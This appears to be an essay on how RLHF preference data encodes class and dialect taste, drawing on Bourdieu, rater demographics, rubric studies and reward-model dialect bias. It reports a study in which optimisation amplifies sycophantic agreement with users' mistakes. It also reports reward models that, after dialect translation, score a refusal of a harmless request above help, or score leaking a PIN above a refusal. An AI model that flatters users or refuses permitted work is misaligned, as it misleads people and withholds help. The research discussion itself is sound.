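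This happens because training maximizes the average score rather than matching the raters' split. Someone who wins a dollar for each correct call of a coin that lands heads 52.6 percent of the time should call heads every time, because every call of tails lowers their expected winnings. In the same way, a model gets the highest average score by always writing the higher-scoring answer, however small its lead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this as the exact result when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and only that penalty keeps the model writing B some of the time.

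How much of B survives depends on the penalty weight, β. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general rule behind the retirement-card example. When β is 0.1, training multiplies the model's starting odds by the raters' odds to the tenth power. Raters' odds of 1.11 therefore multiply the starting odds by only about 2.8, but odds of 1.87 multiply them by more than 500, so a modest skew in the raters' odds becomes a large one in the model's.

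Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even the model trained on the population would write A more than 99.99 percent of the time. The composition of the pool would then make almost no difference to the output, because optimisation would turn even a bare majority into near-unanimity. A representative pool therefore protects a minority taste only if the optimisation is fairly weak.

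The composition of the pool matters most when it changes which answer wins the majority of comparisons. If people without degrees chose A 30 percent of the time instead of 40, A would win 46.8 percent of comparisons in the population but 63.6 percent in the pool. With β at 0.1, a model trained on the population would write A 22 percent of the time, and one trained on the pool would write it 99.6 percent of the time.

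Deference could have the opposite effect and make the pool's composition nearly irrelevant. Suppose people are asked which answer is better written, and those without degrees, out of cultural goodwill, now choose A 60 percent of the time. A would win 64.2 percent of comparisons in the population, almost as many as in the original pool, and a model trained on the population's choices would write A 99.7 percent of the time. Hiring more people without degrees would not help much, because they would often be choosing a style they do not prefer.

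Screening can also create a skewed pool from a representative set of applicants. Suppose 42 percent of applicants have degrees, and the entry quiz consists of ten pairs like this one. The formal answer is always marked correct, and the pass mark is seven. If each choice is independent, 65 percent of degree holders would pass, but only 5.5 percent of the others would. About 90 percent of those who passed would have degrees, although nobody had asked about education. A real quiz would probably also include factual questions, which would weaken this effect unless education also predicted those answers.

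These calculations describe an ideal case, but experiments suggest that the mechanism is real. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied a different bias, the tendency of models to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model draft several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of drafts grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The researchers conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the bias must come from the reward and, when people supply the comparisons, from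 their choices.

Loss of variety is also easy to observe. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimisation and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. It kept naming the doctor Amelia. Most raters probably did not care about the name, but a slight advantage is enough for one option to displace the rest.

Amplifying a majority can correct random errors in raters' choices, much as a vote among several judges would. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37 percent of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been random error. In the example, amplification causes a loss only to the extent that the 34.8 percent of choices for B came from people who actually wanted B.

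### Other explanations for the same result

A model that writes in a formal, restrained style would fit Bourdieu's theory, but it could have acquired that style in other ways.

The style may come from pretraining. The example began with a model that wrote the two answers equally often, which is rare. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that a model's probabilities for two separately generated answers usually differ enormously, especially if one is much longer. If the starting model wrote A, the formal answer, 99 percent of the time, training on a representative population with β at 0.1 would raise this to 99.6 percent. That is hard to distinguish from what the skewed pool produced after an even start. If the population slightly preferred B, as it does when people without degrees choose A 30 percent of the time, the trained model would still write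 A 96 percent of the time. The final output alone is therefore weak evidence about the raters. Better evidence comes from the raters' own choices, or from comparing a model before and after preference training.

The designers' instructions may also be responsible. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preference data, when two answers are both correct and follow instructions, raters should mark one as better if it is significantly clearer or better formatted. Major differences in readability and formatting justify a "much better". A conscientious rater of any background would follow these rules. A follower of Bourdieu could reply that the designers' idea of clarity is a product of their schooling. That may be true, but then the taste belongs to the designers, and hiring different raters would change little. Giving the same instructions to raters with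 different amounts of education would show how much room the rules leave for personal taste.

Differences in skill are the most serious rival explanation, because they would produce much of what Bourdieu's theory predicts. Graduates may choose an answer because it is more accurate or better argued, and trained people may agree with one another because they notice the same faults. A quiz may exclude people who would have made mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that ratings always express genuine preferences, accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by keeping an answer's content the same and changing only its manner. If graduates still prefer the formal version, accuracy cannot be the reason, though they may be better judges of prose. If their preference disappears, skill is the better explanation. Where a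 computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or code, developers can reward correctness directly and taste has little influence.

Raters of any class may also prefer longer or more neatly formatted answers. If formal answers tend to be longer, a preference for length will look like a preference for formality. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters who listened to answers were less sensitive to length than raters who read them. They also explained their choices more in terms of the user and less in terms of depth of content. Some of what looks like a settled taste therefore depends on whether people read or hear the answers. A fair test of the theory would compare answers of equal length and similar layout.

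Random error hides class differences instead of imitating them. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 73.9 percent of the cases they had first marked "much better", but in only 58.6 percent of those marked "slightly better", where coin tosses would have given 50 percent. If a third of all choices were coin tosses, a true difference of 30 points between graduates and others would show up as 20. *Same Words, Different Judgments* estimates that moderately consistent results require three or four raters per item, and that good consistency requires about nine when raters listen to the answers. A study with one rater per item could easily miss a real class difference.

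## Who has been hired to rate model answers, 2022 to 2026

Developers publish little about the people who rate their models' answers. In each group whose education is on record, most raters had degrees, from OpenAI's contractors in 2022 to American freelancers in 2025. Their pay varies much more, with some earning hundreds of dollars an hour and others about $15. The surveys did not report what the raters' parents did for a living, which was one of Bourdieu's standard questions.

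### The first pools

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, on the choices of about 40 contractors it found through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Two had stopped at high school, ten had an undergraduate degree and seven had a master's. Three-quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent and Americans 17 percent. About half the contractors did not respond, so the share of respondents with degrees, 89 percent, is only a rough estimate for the whole group.

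OpenAI chose its raters by testing a larger group of candidates, who flagged text that might upset someone, ranked several answers by overall quality and wrote replies to delicate requests. It looked for about 75 percent agreement between the candidates' flags and rankings and those of its own researchers, but did not apply the cut-off rigidly. It also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, because it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

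The ranking test used the researchers' own preferences as its answer key, so it could have selected people who shared their taste. OpenAI had a partial check on this in a second group it hired from the same companies, who had not taken the tests and whose choices were not used in training. They favoured InstructGPT's answers about as often as the screened group did, and agreed with one another in about 77 percent of comparisons, against 73 percent for the screened group. The tests therefore seem to have made little difference to taste. But if nearly everyone those companies supplied had a degree, there were few people of other backgrounds to screen out.

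In 2022, Anthropic recruited American workers online as raters and selected them mostly for the "sophistication and variation" of their written conversations with the model, not for agreement with its staff. That comes close to hiring for cultural capital. Even so, the researchers and the workers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons. Google published tables the same year describing the raters of its LaMDA chatbot and acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented.

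Meta's screening for Llama 2 in 2023 was stricter. Candidates took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. A later test had 31 questions in which they graded and ranked answers, and they passed if they matched the preferences of Meta's own team on more than 26.

None of these companies published the education of the candidates who failed, so it is uncertain whether the tests changed the class make-up of the pool or left it as recruitment had shaped it.

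### American raters in 2025

Oxford Economics, a consultancy, surveyed American raters in October 2025 for Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). It emailed a random selection of people who worked through Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and analysed 914 responses after discarding careless and incomplete ones. Scale AI paid for the study and was consulted on the questions. The consultancy gave no response rate and did not survey rival platforms, so the results describe the Outlier raters who chose to reply.

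Of these raters, 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and 41 percent had a master's, professional or doctoral degree, compared with 17 percent of the workforce. Women made up 58 percent of the sample. About two-thirds of respondents were white, 14 percent Asian, 13 percent Black and 9 percent Hispanic.

Oxford Economics attributed the raters' high level of education to the difficulty of the work, which often requires expert knowledge. The raters' own answers only partly support this. When asked which skills mattered most, 94 percent named attention to detail and 88 percent named the ability to follow complex instructions, but only 39 percent named expertise in a subject. The two most common fields of work were language, at 21 percent, and creative writing, at 18 percent, where there is often no correct answer.

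Academic researchers also recruit educated raters, but pay them much less. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 61 people compared ways out of moral dilemmas, some written by humans and some by language models. All had degrees, and they earned an average of $9.25 an hour. More than half lived in or came from Britain or the United States.

| Group | People | Degree | Master's or higher |
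|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors who replied, 2022 | 19 | 89% | 37% |
| Outlier raters in the US, 2025 | 911 | 84% | 41% |
| Raters of moral alternatives, 2026 | 61 | 100% | 43% |
| US workforce | – | 42% | 17% |

### Journalists, lawyers and doctors

Some companies now ask for a degree from a prestigious university. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, offered $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials in an undated job listing titled *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. Applicants needed to be taking or have recently finished a master's, or to have two or three years' experience and a "Bachelors from a prestigious institution". They then had a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and took a short paid test. The prestige condition ranks applicants by the standing of their schools, though Mercor may treat that standing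 as a sign of ability. Bourdieu thought cultural capital usually gets its market value through this kind of ranking.

According to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Turing were recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and paying some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, so few of them can have earned hundreds of dollars an hour for a full day.

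Many of the writers hired as raters came because their trades were shrinking. Nieman Lab described how a recruiter approached McCanna, a journalist with a new master's degree and no experience of data work. American news organisations had cut nearly 5,000 jobs in 2024, and McCanna was competing with thousands of applicants for magazine posts. Futurism relayed the case of a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor and joked about training AI to take the job.

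The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 such workers for a 2026 feature that Longreads excerpted. They included people who had written for television and a freelance journalist who had moved into marketing and then lost that career to AI. Her first project stopped two days after she joined. An illustrator in her fifties, who had lost 85 percent of her usual work, was tagging videos for $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project. The company then offered thousands of people the same task at $16. Software tracked workers' time, and managers dropped people who worked too slowly.

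Reporters look for striking cases, so these interviews can't show how common such careers are, but Scale AI's survey offers some support. Among raters who also had a job or a business, the two largest groups worked in education and training (19 percent) and in arts, design, entertainment and media (16 percent). Bourdieu found legitimate taste strongest in these occupations.

### Raters in Africa and Asia

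American surveys don't cover the people in poorer countries who have done much of this work. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up more than 40% of the InstructGPT contractors who gave their nationality. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines were working for Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, and that many complained of low or missing pay.

Time magazine reported in January 2023 that employees of the outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Their labels trained a filter for harmful text. Because they were not choosing the better of two answers, the case is evidence about pay and working conditions, not about whose taste influenced ChatGPT. Even so, some people later blamed African raters for chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve".

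Poorly paid data workers can be well educated. In 2024 the American programme 60 Minutes interviewed a Kenyan data worker who had a degree in mathematics and had struggled to find other work. If he is typical, the overseas pools may be as highly educated as the American ones, but a few interviews aren't enough to estimate the percentage of workers with degrees.

Bourdieu's scheme is also harder to apply across borders. He measured a person's position within one national society, where employers and teachers roughly agree on what a diploma is worth. A graduate in Manila may belong to an educated minority at home but have little status with the American company that sets the task. Such a rater would also have learned at school what counts as good English, perhaps more thoroughly than an American who grew up speaking it.

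Developers have disclosed less about raters as the industry has grown. OpenAI withheld details of its training methods and data when it released GPT-4 in 2023. In the technical document that accompanied Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic said it paid workers to select preferred answers and committed to fair pay, but it did not describe the workers' education or nationality. Workers often don't know whose model they are training, and their contracts forbid them to reveal it if they find out. Without these details, outsiders can't check how far raters represent the public.

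### Where these people stand in Bourdieu's scheme

Bourdieu placed university teachers, artists and intellectuals in the dominated fraction of the dominant class, subordinate to owners and executives. Raters who teach or write for a living seem like clear members of that fraction.

Their finances partly fit that description. In Scale AI's survey, 87 percent used the income for living costs and 31 percent for medical expenses. If the work ended, 39 percent would cut their spending and 13 percent would borrow. But 48 percent saved some of the money, and rating was a sideline for the 23 percent who had a full-time job elsewhere. Of those with other work, almost a third described themselves as senior managers or leaders.

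A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, found a poorer workforce. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Eighty-six percent worried about meeting their financial commitments, and a quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid. The sample was small and not random, and a union has reason to look for hardship, just as Scale AI has reason to look for satisfied freelancers. Both surveys could be accurate, since they reached different people. Many data workers have regular shifts with a contractor instead of choosing tasks on a platform.

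Raters who work longer hours supply more preference data. Nearly three-quarters of the Outlier raters with full-time jobs spent fewer than 20 hours a week on the platform, compared with 54 percent of all respondents. People without a secure job therefore probably supply a larger share of the feedback than their share of the raters.

Raters are not the ruling class on any reading of Bourdieu. They own none of the companies, follow other people's instructions and can lose the work overnight. A degree does not make them members of that class either, since 42 percent of American workers have one. A partner in a law firm who rates answers in the evening does belong to the dominant class, and an established novelist might belong to its poorer fraction. But an anonymous contractor whose choices go to an unnamed client lacks the standing that Bourdieu's professors and artists had to declare what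 was good through appointments, reviews and prizes.

Many raters resemble another group in *Distinction*, the young people of the 1960s and 1970s whose diplomas were worth less than they had been led to expect. Bourdieu argued that as more people gained qualifications, each qualification led to a lower position, and its holders often moved into new and ill-defined jobs in media, advertising and the arts. He placed much of this group in the middle of the class structure. A journalism graduate who checks chatbot answers while applying for jobs would fit there, as would a laid-off illustrator.

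Bourdieu's theory predicts different choices depending on raters' class position. A skew towards legitimate taste requires raters to have cultural capital, not power, and they have plenty of it. But people at ease with high culture feel free to like a joke or a plain sentence, whereas cultural goodwill makes middle-class people anxious to be correct. If most raters are middle class, they should tend to choose the conspicuously proper answer, especially when a supervisor is checking. Testing this would require data on raters' family backgrounds as well as their degrees, and neither survey published such data.

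### From choosing answers to writing criteria

Raters increasingly write *rubrics* instead of choosing between two answers. A rubric lists the criteria for judging an answer and assigns points to each. A marker, often another language model, scores each new answer against the rubric, and the developer can use the total as the reward in training. A rubric for a legal memo might give two points for identifying the relevant clause and deduct one for citing an invented case.

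Developers turned to rubrics because preference data had produced models that sounded clever but made too many mistakes. They could test code by running it, but no such test exists for advertising copy or financial advice, so they paid professionals to write down the standards of their trade. Dzieza found a job listing for experts in North American teenage humour who could explain the jokes clearly and logically.

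Writing a rubric takes a different skill from judging well. If Bourdieu was right that people seldom know the rules behind their own taste, experts probably leave some of what they know out of their rubrics.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared two ways of rating model answers, choosing between pairs and scoring each answer with a rubric. They recruited 51 practising lawyers and used 30 realistic legal tasks. Eleven of the lawyers came from two large American firms and took part pro bono, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision and nuance. The lawyers used one of the two methods on each task they completed, and other legal experts had written the rubrics.

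Choosing worked much better than scoring with a rubric. For each task, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments to rank the three levels, then compared that ranking with the intended order, using a measure that equals 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. Choices averaged 0.908 and rubric scores 0.150. A typical choice also took less than two minutes, compared with almost five for a rubric score.

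Individual choices were much less reliable than the pooled ranking. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer 66.9 percent of the time, and it scored higher on the rubrics 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The ranking was near-perfect because it pooled about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 67 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93 percent of the time.

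This may be evidence that lawyers recognise quality they can't put into words, but there are other explanations. Better answers were usually longer. The researchers brought lawyers back to judge 300 pairs after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over chance. The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it, and thorough legal work may need more words. The rubrics may also have used the wrong criteria, since answers from different levels got the same points on about three-quarters of criterion-by-criterion comparisons. And the advantage of choosing was smallest among the most senior lawyers, who should have had the most unspoken knowledge.

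The study also illustrates how widely economic position can vary within one profession. Yang and colleagues estimated the value of the lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour for those from large firms and $125 an hour for those from the Snorkel AI group. A record of raters' occupations alone would miss this difference because it would list both groups as lawyers.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's taste can be captured by written criteria. They used people's past decisions, such as which papers won prizes, which news stories reached a homepage and which short stories readers voted for. Their collection covers 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from mathematics to humour.

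For each task they trained three kinds of predictor. One used only checks that a computer program can run. Another added criteria in words, which a language model applied to each text. The third also read the text itself and could learn patterns that nobody had stated. The researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, where guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable taste that the criteria capture is then

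(score with criteria − 0.5)/(score with full text − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the scores were 0.665 and 0.792, or 0.165 and 0.292 above 0.5, so the criteria captured about 57 percent of what could be predicted. The unexplained part was largest in creative writing and academic peer review, at 34 to 39 percent, and was 26 percent in mathematics and 28 percent in programming. For votes on jokes, the criteria captured about 85 percent of what could be predicted, more than the researchers expected.

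Spangher and colleagues tried to close these gaps by searching for more criteria, rewording them and using stronger models to apply them, but the gaps remained. They also removed the influence of irrelevant clues such as the time of posting. They did not claim that what remains is unspoken human knowledge, because they could only rule out other explanations one at a time.

The results offer little support for the idea that educated taste is especially hard to put into words. The judges' typical education did not predict the size of the gap. Experts' selections were the easiest to capture, popular votes were the hardest, and best-of lists of stories showed no gap. This may be because editors and juries share an explicit vocabulary that a crowd lacks. However, comparing average education across tasks is a crude test, and voters on a writing forum are not representative of the public.

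Optimising for written criteria can also change which text is chosen. For one prompt about a necromancer, the predictor based on criteria selected a scene full of dialogue that scored highly on escalation and payoff, while the full predictor selected a quiet first-person account. Across 7,236 machine-written stories, the full predictor gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Bourdieu would have associated these qualities with attention to form, yet the predictor learned this weighting from readers' votes. If rubrics tend to miss these qualities, a developer who replaces choices with rubrics might weaken one part of legitimate taste while hiring more highly educated people to define quality.

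Rubrics also give more influence to whoever writes them. In the retirement-card example, the minority who preferred the rhyming card still narrowed the gap between the two scores. If a professional writes a criterion that rewards restraint, it applies to every card, and people who like rhymes have no influence unless someone consults them. But a developer can read a written criterion, ask whose preference it expresses and remove it. That is much harder with a reward model trained on thousands of unexplained choices.

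## African American Language in seventeen reward models

Bourdieu (1991), in *Language and Symbolic Power*, extended the argument of *Distinction* to speech. He compared conversation to a market, in which listeners understand what a person says and also put a value on how they say it. When a country's schools teach one official language and its better jobs require it, people measure every dialect "of class, region or ethnic group" against that language.

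Bourdieu's best example comes from Béarn, in south-western France. The mayor of Pau addressed an audience in the local language, Béarnais, at a ceremony for a poet, and a newspaper reported that this "thoughtful gesture" had greatly moved them. Bourdieu contrasted the mayor with a peasant who had won the most votes in his village but did not dream of becoming mayor because he "didn't know how to speak", by which he meant French. The crowd could admire the mayor's gesture only because they, like the peasant, took French to be the proper language for such occasions.

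Bourdieu drew two conclusions that are relevant to raters. The first is that many more people agree on which variety of a language is best than can speak it, which is a linguistic form of cultural goodwill. The second is that the official variety has its greatest advantage on formal occasions, while speaking a dialect among friends may be little or no disadvantage.

Bourdieu also tended to assume that a country has a single linguistic market. Woolard (2023), in *Bourdieu and the economics of language in Catalonia*, describes an exception. Spanish schools and public institutions marginalised Catalan under Franco, yet soon after the return to democracy, young people from both language groups thought people seemed more distinguished when they spoke Catalan. Many Catalan speakers were well off, and that was apparently enough to give their language prestige without the schools' help.

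African American Language has had neither kind of support. It is a variety of English with its own grammar, which allows speakers to leave out "is", for example, or use two negatives for a single denial. Common estimates are that 80 to 90 percent of Black Americans speak it. A reward model's score is close to what Bourdieu calls a price. If raters apply the norms of school English, the same content should score lower in this dialect.

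### Making the pairs

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 public reward models score African American Language and White Mainstream English. Twelve were standard reward models, and the other five were language models trained by direct preference optimisation, from which researchers can calculate an equivalent score. "White Mainstream English" is the paper's term for what other linguists call Standard American English, chosen because "standard" makes the usage of white Americans sound neutral. This objection is close to Bourdieu's idea of misrecognition.

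Mire and colleagues drew mainly on RewardBench, a public test in which each request has a better and a worse answer. Human raters chose some of the better answers, while others count as better because they came from the stronger of two language models. After removing examples that contained computer code, the researchers had 1,843 left.

They translated these into African American Language with two sets of rules. Ten rules changed the grammar, and three speakers of the dialect had judged each acceptable at least 91 percent of the time. Ten more changed the spelling to suggest pronunciation. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated the spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

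The translations can be very odd. A correct answer to an arithmetic question became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and "euthanize" became "ufenize". A program that estimates how closely a text resembles the tweets of different American communities rated the translated answers only 10 percent similar to African American Language and about 60 percent similar to white usage. It rated real African American writing 39 percent similar to African American Language and 34 percent similar to white usage.

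The researchers also had 2,365 pairs written by people. Most paired a tweet in African American Language with a rewrite in mainstream English. These are much better examples of the dialect, but they don't respond to a request, so the reward models had to score them with the request left blank.

### Accuracy, preference and steering

Mire and colleagues first tested whether reward models still scored the better answer higher after translation into African American Language. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model had correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a partner's iPhone PIN. After translation, it scored "1234" above the refusal. When a user asked how to "kill" the lights, another model had given the higher score to instructions for turning them off, but after translation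 it gave the higher score to a refusal to help with harmful activities.

A likely cause is that the dialect is rare in reward models' training data. In the preference data behind the 13 models whose sources were public, the average resemblance to African American Language was 5 to 8 percent. But the translation may also have damaged the better answers more than the worse ones. In several of the published failures, the better answer is a long paragraph with many altered spellings, and the worse one is a number or a short refusal, which the translation rules could hardly change. When a reward model scores the wrong answer "22.5" above a correct but garbled calculation, the garbling may be the reason.

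The second question was whether reward models score the mainstream version of a text higher than its translation. Mire and colleagues measured this with an effect size, the average gap in scores divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. A positive number means the mainstream version scored higher. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Range of effect sizes | Mainstream higher | African American Language higher | No clear difference |
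|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated answers | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 models | 0 | 0 |
| Texts written by people | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Replies to requests in African American Language (machine-translated) | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Replies to requests in mainstream English (machine-translated) | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The effect averages 0.68 across the models on the machine translations, but −0.07 on the texts written by people, slightly in favour of African American Language. The negative average is partly explained by the five models trained by direct preference optimisation, four of which gave the dialect higher scores. But the standard reward models show no general penalty either, as five scored the mainstream version higher, five scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference.

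The claim that reward models generally mark down African American Language therefore depends on text that no speaker wrote. Mire and colleagues acknowledge that their results on human writing are mixed, and suggest that this is partly because tweets without a request are unlike anything a reward model normally scores. That is a good reason to distrust the second row of the table, but it doesn't make the first row better evidence about the dialect. They also found that nine of the 17 models gave human-written texts lower scores the more closely they resembled African American Language. But this compares texts on different subjects, and the other eight models showed the opposite pattern.

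A useful control would have been to misspell the mainstream answers just as heavily. If their scores fell as far, the penalty would be for bad spelling. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) ran a similar control on language models answering reasoning questions. Accuracy fell by about 3 points when the question was in African American Language, and by no more than 1.2 when it contained random misspellings or was in another language. This suggests that the dialect causes difficulties beyond unfamiliar spelling. However, the study measured how accurately models answer questions, not how reward models score answers.

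The third question was whether reward models favour replies in the user's own dialect. The user's dialect made little difference. When the request was in African American Language, all 17 models still scored the mainstream English reply higher, with an average effect of 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the request was in mainstream English. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to answer in mainstream English however the user wrote. But the replies in this test were also machine translations, so the preference may again be for normal spelling.

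Language models show a similar tendency without any reward model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that a mainstream continuation was more predictable to six language models even after a passage in the dialect. When they had to choose between two continuations, most of the models picked the mainstream one, but Google's Gemma-3 picked the dialect one 63 percent of the time.

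### Reward models in 2026

Yang also tested ten newer reward models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. This test changed only the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, which avoids the problem of garbled answers. Eight of the ten models gave significantly different scores for the two dialects. Scores were higher with mainstream questions in algorithms, but higher with African American Language questions in logic and planning. No effect was larger than 0.25.

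Even a large gap of this kind might not affect what a chatbot learns, because lowering the score of every answer to a question in dialect by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that the harm comes when a reward model rewards different answers for different groups, such as a warm tone for one and a plain list for another. They studied race and gender stated in the request, not dialect. A current reward model gave the same response a higher score when the request mentioned a white or male person, and the increase was larger for responses originally written for such requests. Standard reinforcement learning then improved the chatbot's answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

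The format of preference data may also matter. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), language models scored tweets in two dialects on positive and negative traits. They gave tweets in African American Language lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones even when rating tweets separately, and the bias grew when they compared the two dialects directly. Human raters also compare answers directly, although they may not react as language models do.

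Some of the gap exists before any rater is involved. Yang measured how well nine models predicted text after pretraining alone. Their average penalty per word or part of a word was 0.56 higher for African American Language, on the same logarithmic scale as the penalty used to train reward models. That is roughly equivalent to having 1.75 times as many plausible continuations to choose from. Developers normally build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it can start out worse at reading the dialect whoever the raters are.

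### Race and class

None of these experiments recorded anyone's class. African American Language is a marker of race, and if four-fifths or more of Black Americans speak it, its speakers must include many doctors and lawyers. Many Americans nevertheless associate it with poverty, according to *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025). A low score for the dialect could therefore reflect prejudice against Black people, prejudice against poor people, or both. Bourdieu's theory covers all three cases, since he thought the official language devalues both ethnic and class dialects. But the result cannot show that class has an effect of its own.

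To isolate class, researchers would have to compare speakers of the same race. Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *Classist Tools*, using 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 British and American films and television series. They used fiction because collecting real people's speech along with their class would raise privacy problems. They labelled each production by the class and race of its main characters, so *The Sopranos* counted as lower-class and white and *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* as middle- to upper-class and Black.

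Speech-recognition programs made fewer mistakes with productions about higher-class characters and with productions about white characters. Grammar-correction programs changed more lines from lower-class productions. In *Trainspotting*, one program changed "off the skag", meaning off heroin, to "off the grid". It also corrected the grammar of the royal family in *The Crown*, so upper-class characters were not exempt. However, the researchers counted corrected lines, and their American material had more than twice as many lines from lower-class shows as from upper-class ones, which may account for some of the difference.

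The measure for language models was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less accurately. The table gives the averages for the American productions.

| Main characters | Lower class | Lower to middle | Middle | Middle to upper | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 329 | – | – | 260 | – |
| White | 275 | 343 | 229 | 206 | 302 |

Cercas Curry and colleagues concluded that lower class goes with higher perplexity. The comparison between Black characters fits that conclusion, but the upper-class white dialogue had higher perplexity than the lower-class white dialogue. The upper-class white dialogue all came from one comedy, *Arrested Development*, and the middle-class white dialogue all came from *Big Little Lies*. With so few productions, differences between scriptwriters could easily be mistaken for differences between classes.

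Cercas Curry and colleagues tested both Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, and Zephyr-7B, an assistant that other developers had made from it using preference data. Lower-class dialogue had 22 percent higher perplexity than middle- to upper-class dialogue in Mistral and 25 percent higher in Zephyr, so most of the gap existed before the preference training. They did not test reward models, so it is still unknown whether these give lower scores to white working-class English.

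### Whether speakers want the dialect from a chatbot

A reward that pushes chatbots towards mainstream English counts as skew only if their users would prefer something else. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans who knew African American Language how a language model should write in seven situations, from customer service to text messages. Most wanted either mainstream English or the option to switch between the two. They leaned towards mainstream English for email and other formal uses and were more open to the dialect in casual ones. Models' inability to write the dialect does not explain these preferences, because in a separate test Black Americans found models' attempts about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and not mocking.

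In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had speakers of African American Language judge chatbots that gave the same content in different varieties of English. In writing, participants often rated the dialect versions lower than the mainstream one. In speech, listeners favoured an African American voice that used the dialect lightly.

Bourdieu would have expected speakers to want mainstream English on formal occasions. The linguist William Labov had praised Black children from poor neighbourhoods for speaking more precisely than wordy middle-class teenagers. Bourdieu objected that such praise does not change the ranking, because speakers of a low-ranked dialect also apply the official norm. But people can also have practical reasons to want mainstream English. An email in dialect may lose them a job, and a company's chatbot that addresses them in it may seem as condescending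 as the mayor of Pau seemed to Bourdieu. If Finch's listeners were simply deferring to the norm, they should have favoured mainstream English in speech as well. African American Language is mainly spoken, and the strongest written versions in that experiment averaged more than three respelled pronunciations per turn, so some readers may have disliked the spelling rather than the dialect.

Both groups of researchers recruited people willing to take part in research, and 81 of Sandoval's 104 respondents had at least some college education. Speakers with less schooling, whom Bourdieu's theory most concerns, might answer differently. People who want replies in mainstream English still need a chatbot to understand them when they write in their own dialect. If the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured also occurs with real speakers' writing, it would disadvantage those speakers whichever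 variety they prefer to read.

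## The word "delve" and the taste for formal vocabulary

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that an email proposing a new project to him had used the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. According to TheCable, a Nigerian news site, he also argued that people use some words only when they are writing and "want to sound clever". Many of those who objected were Nigerians, for whom the word was ordinary.

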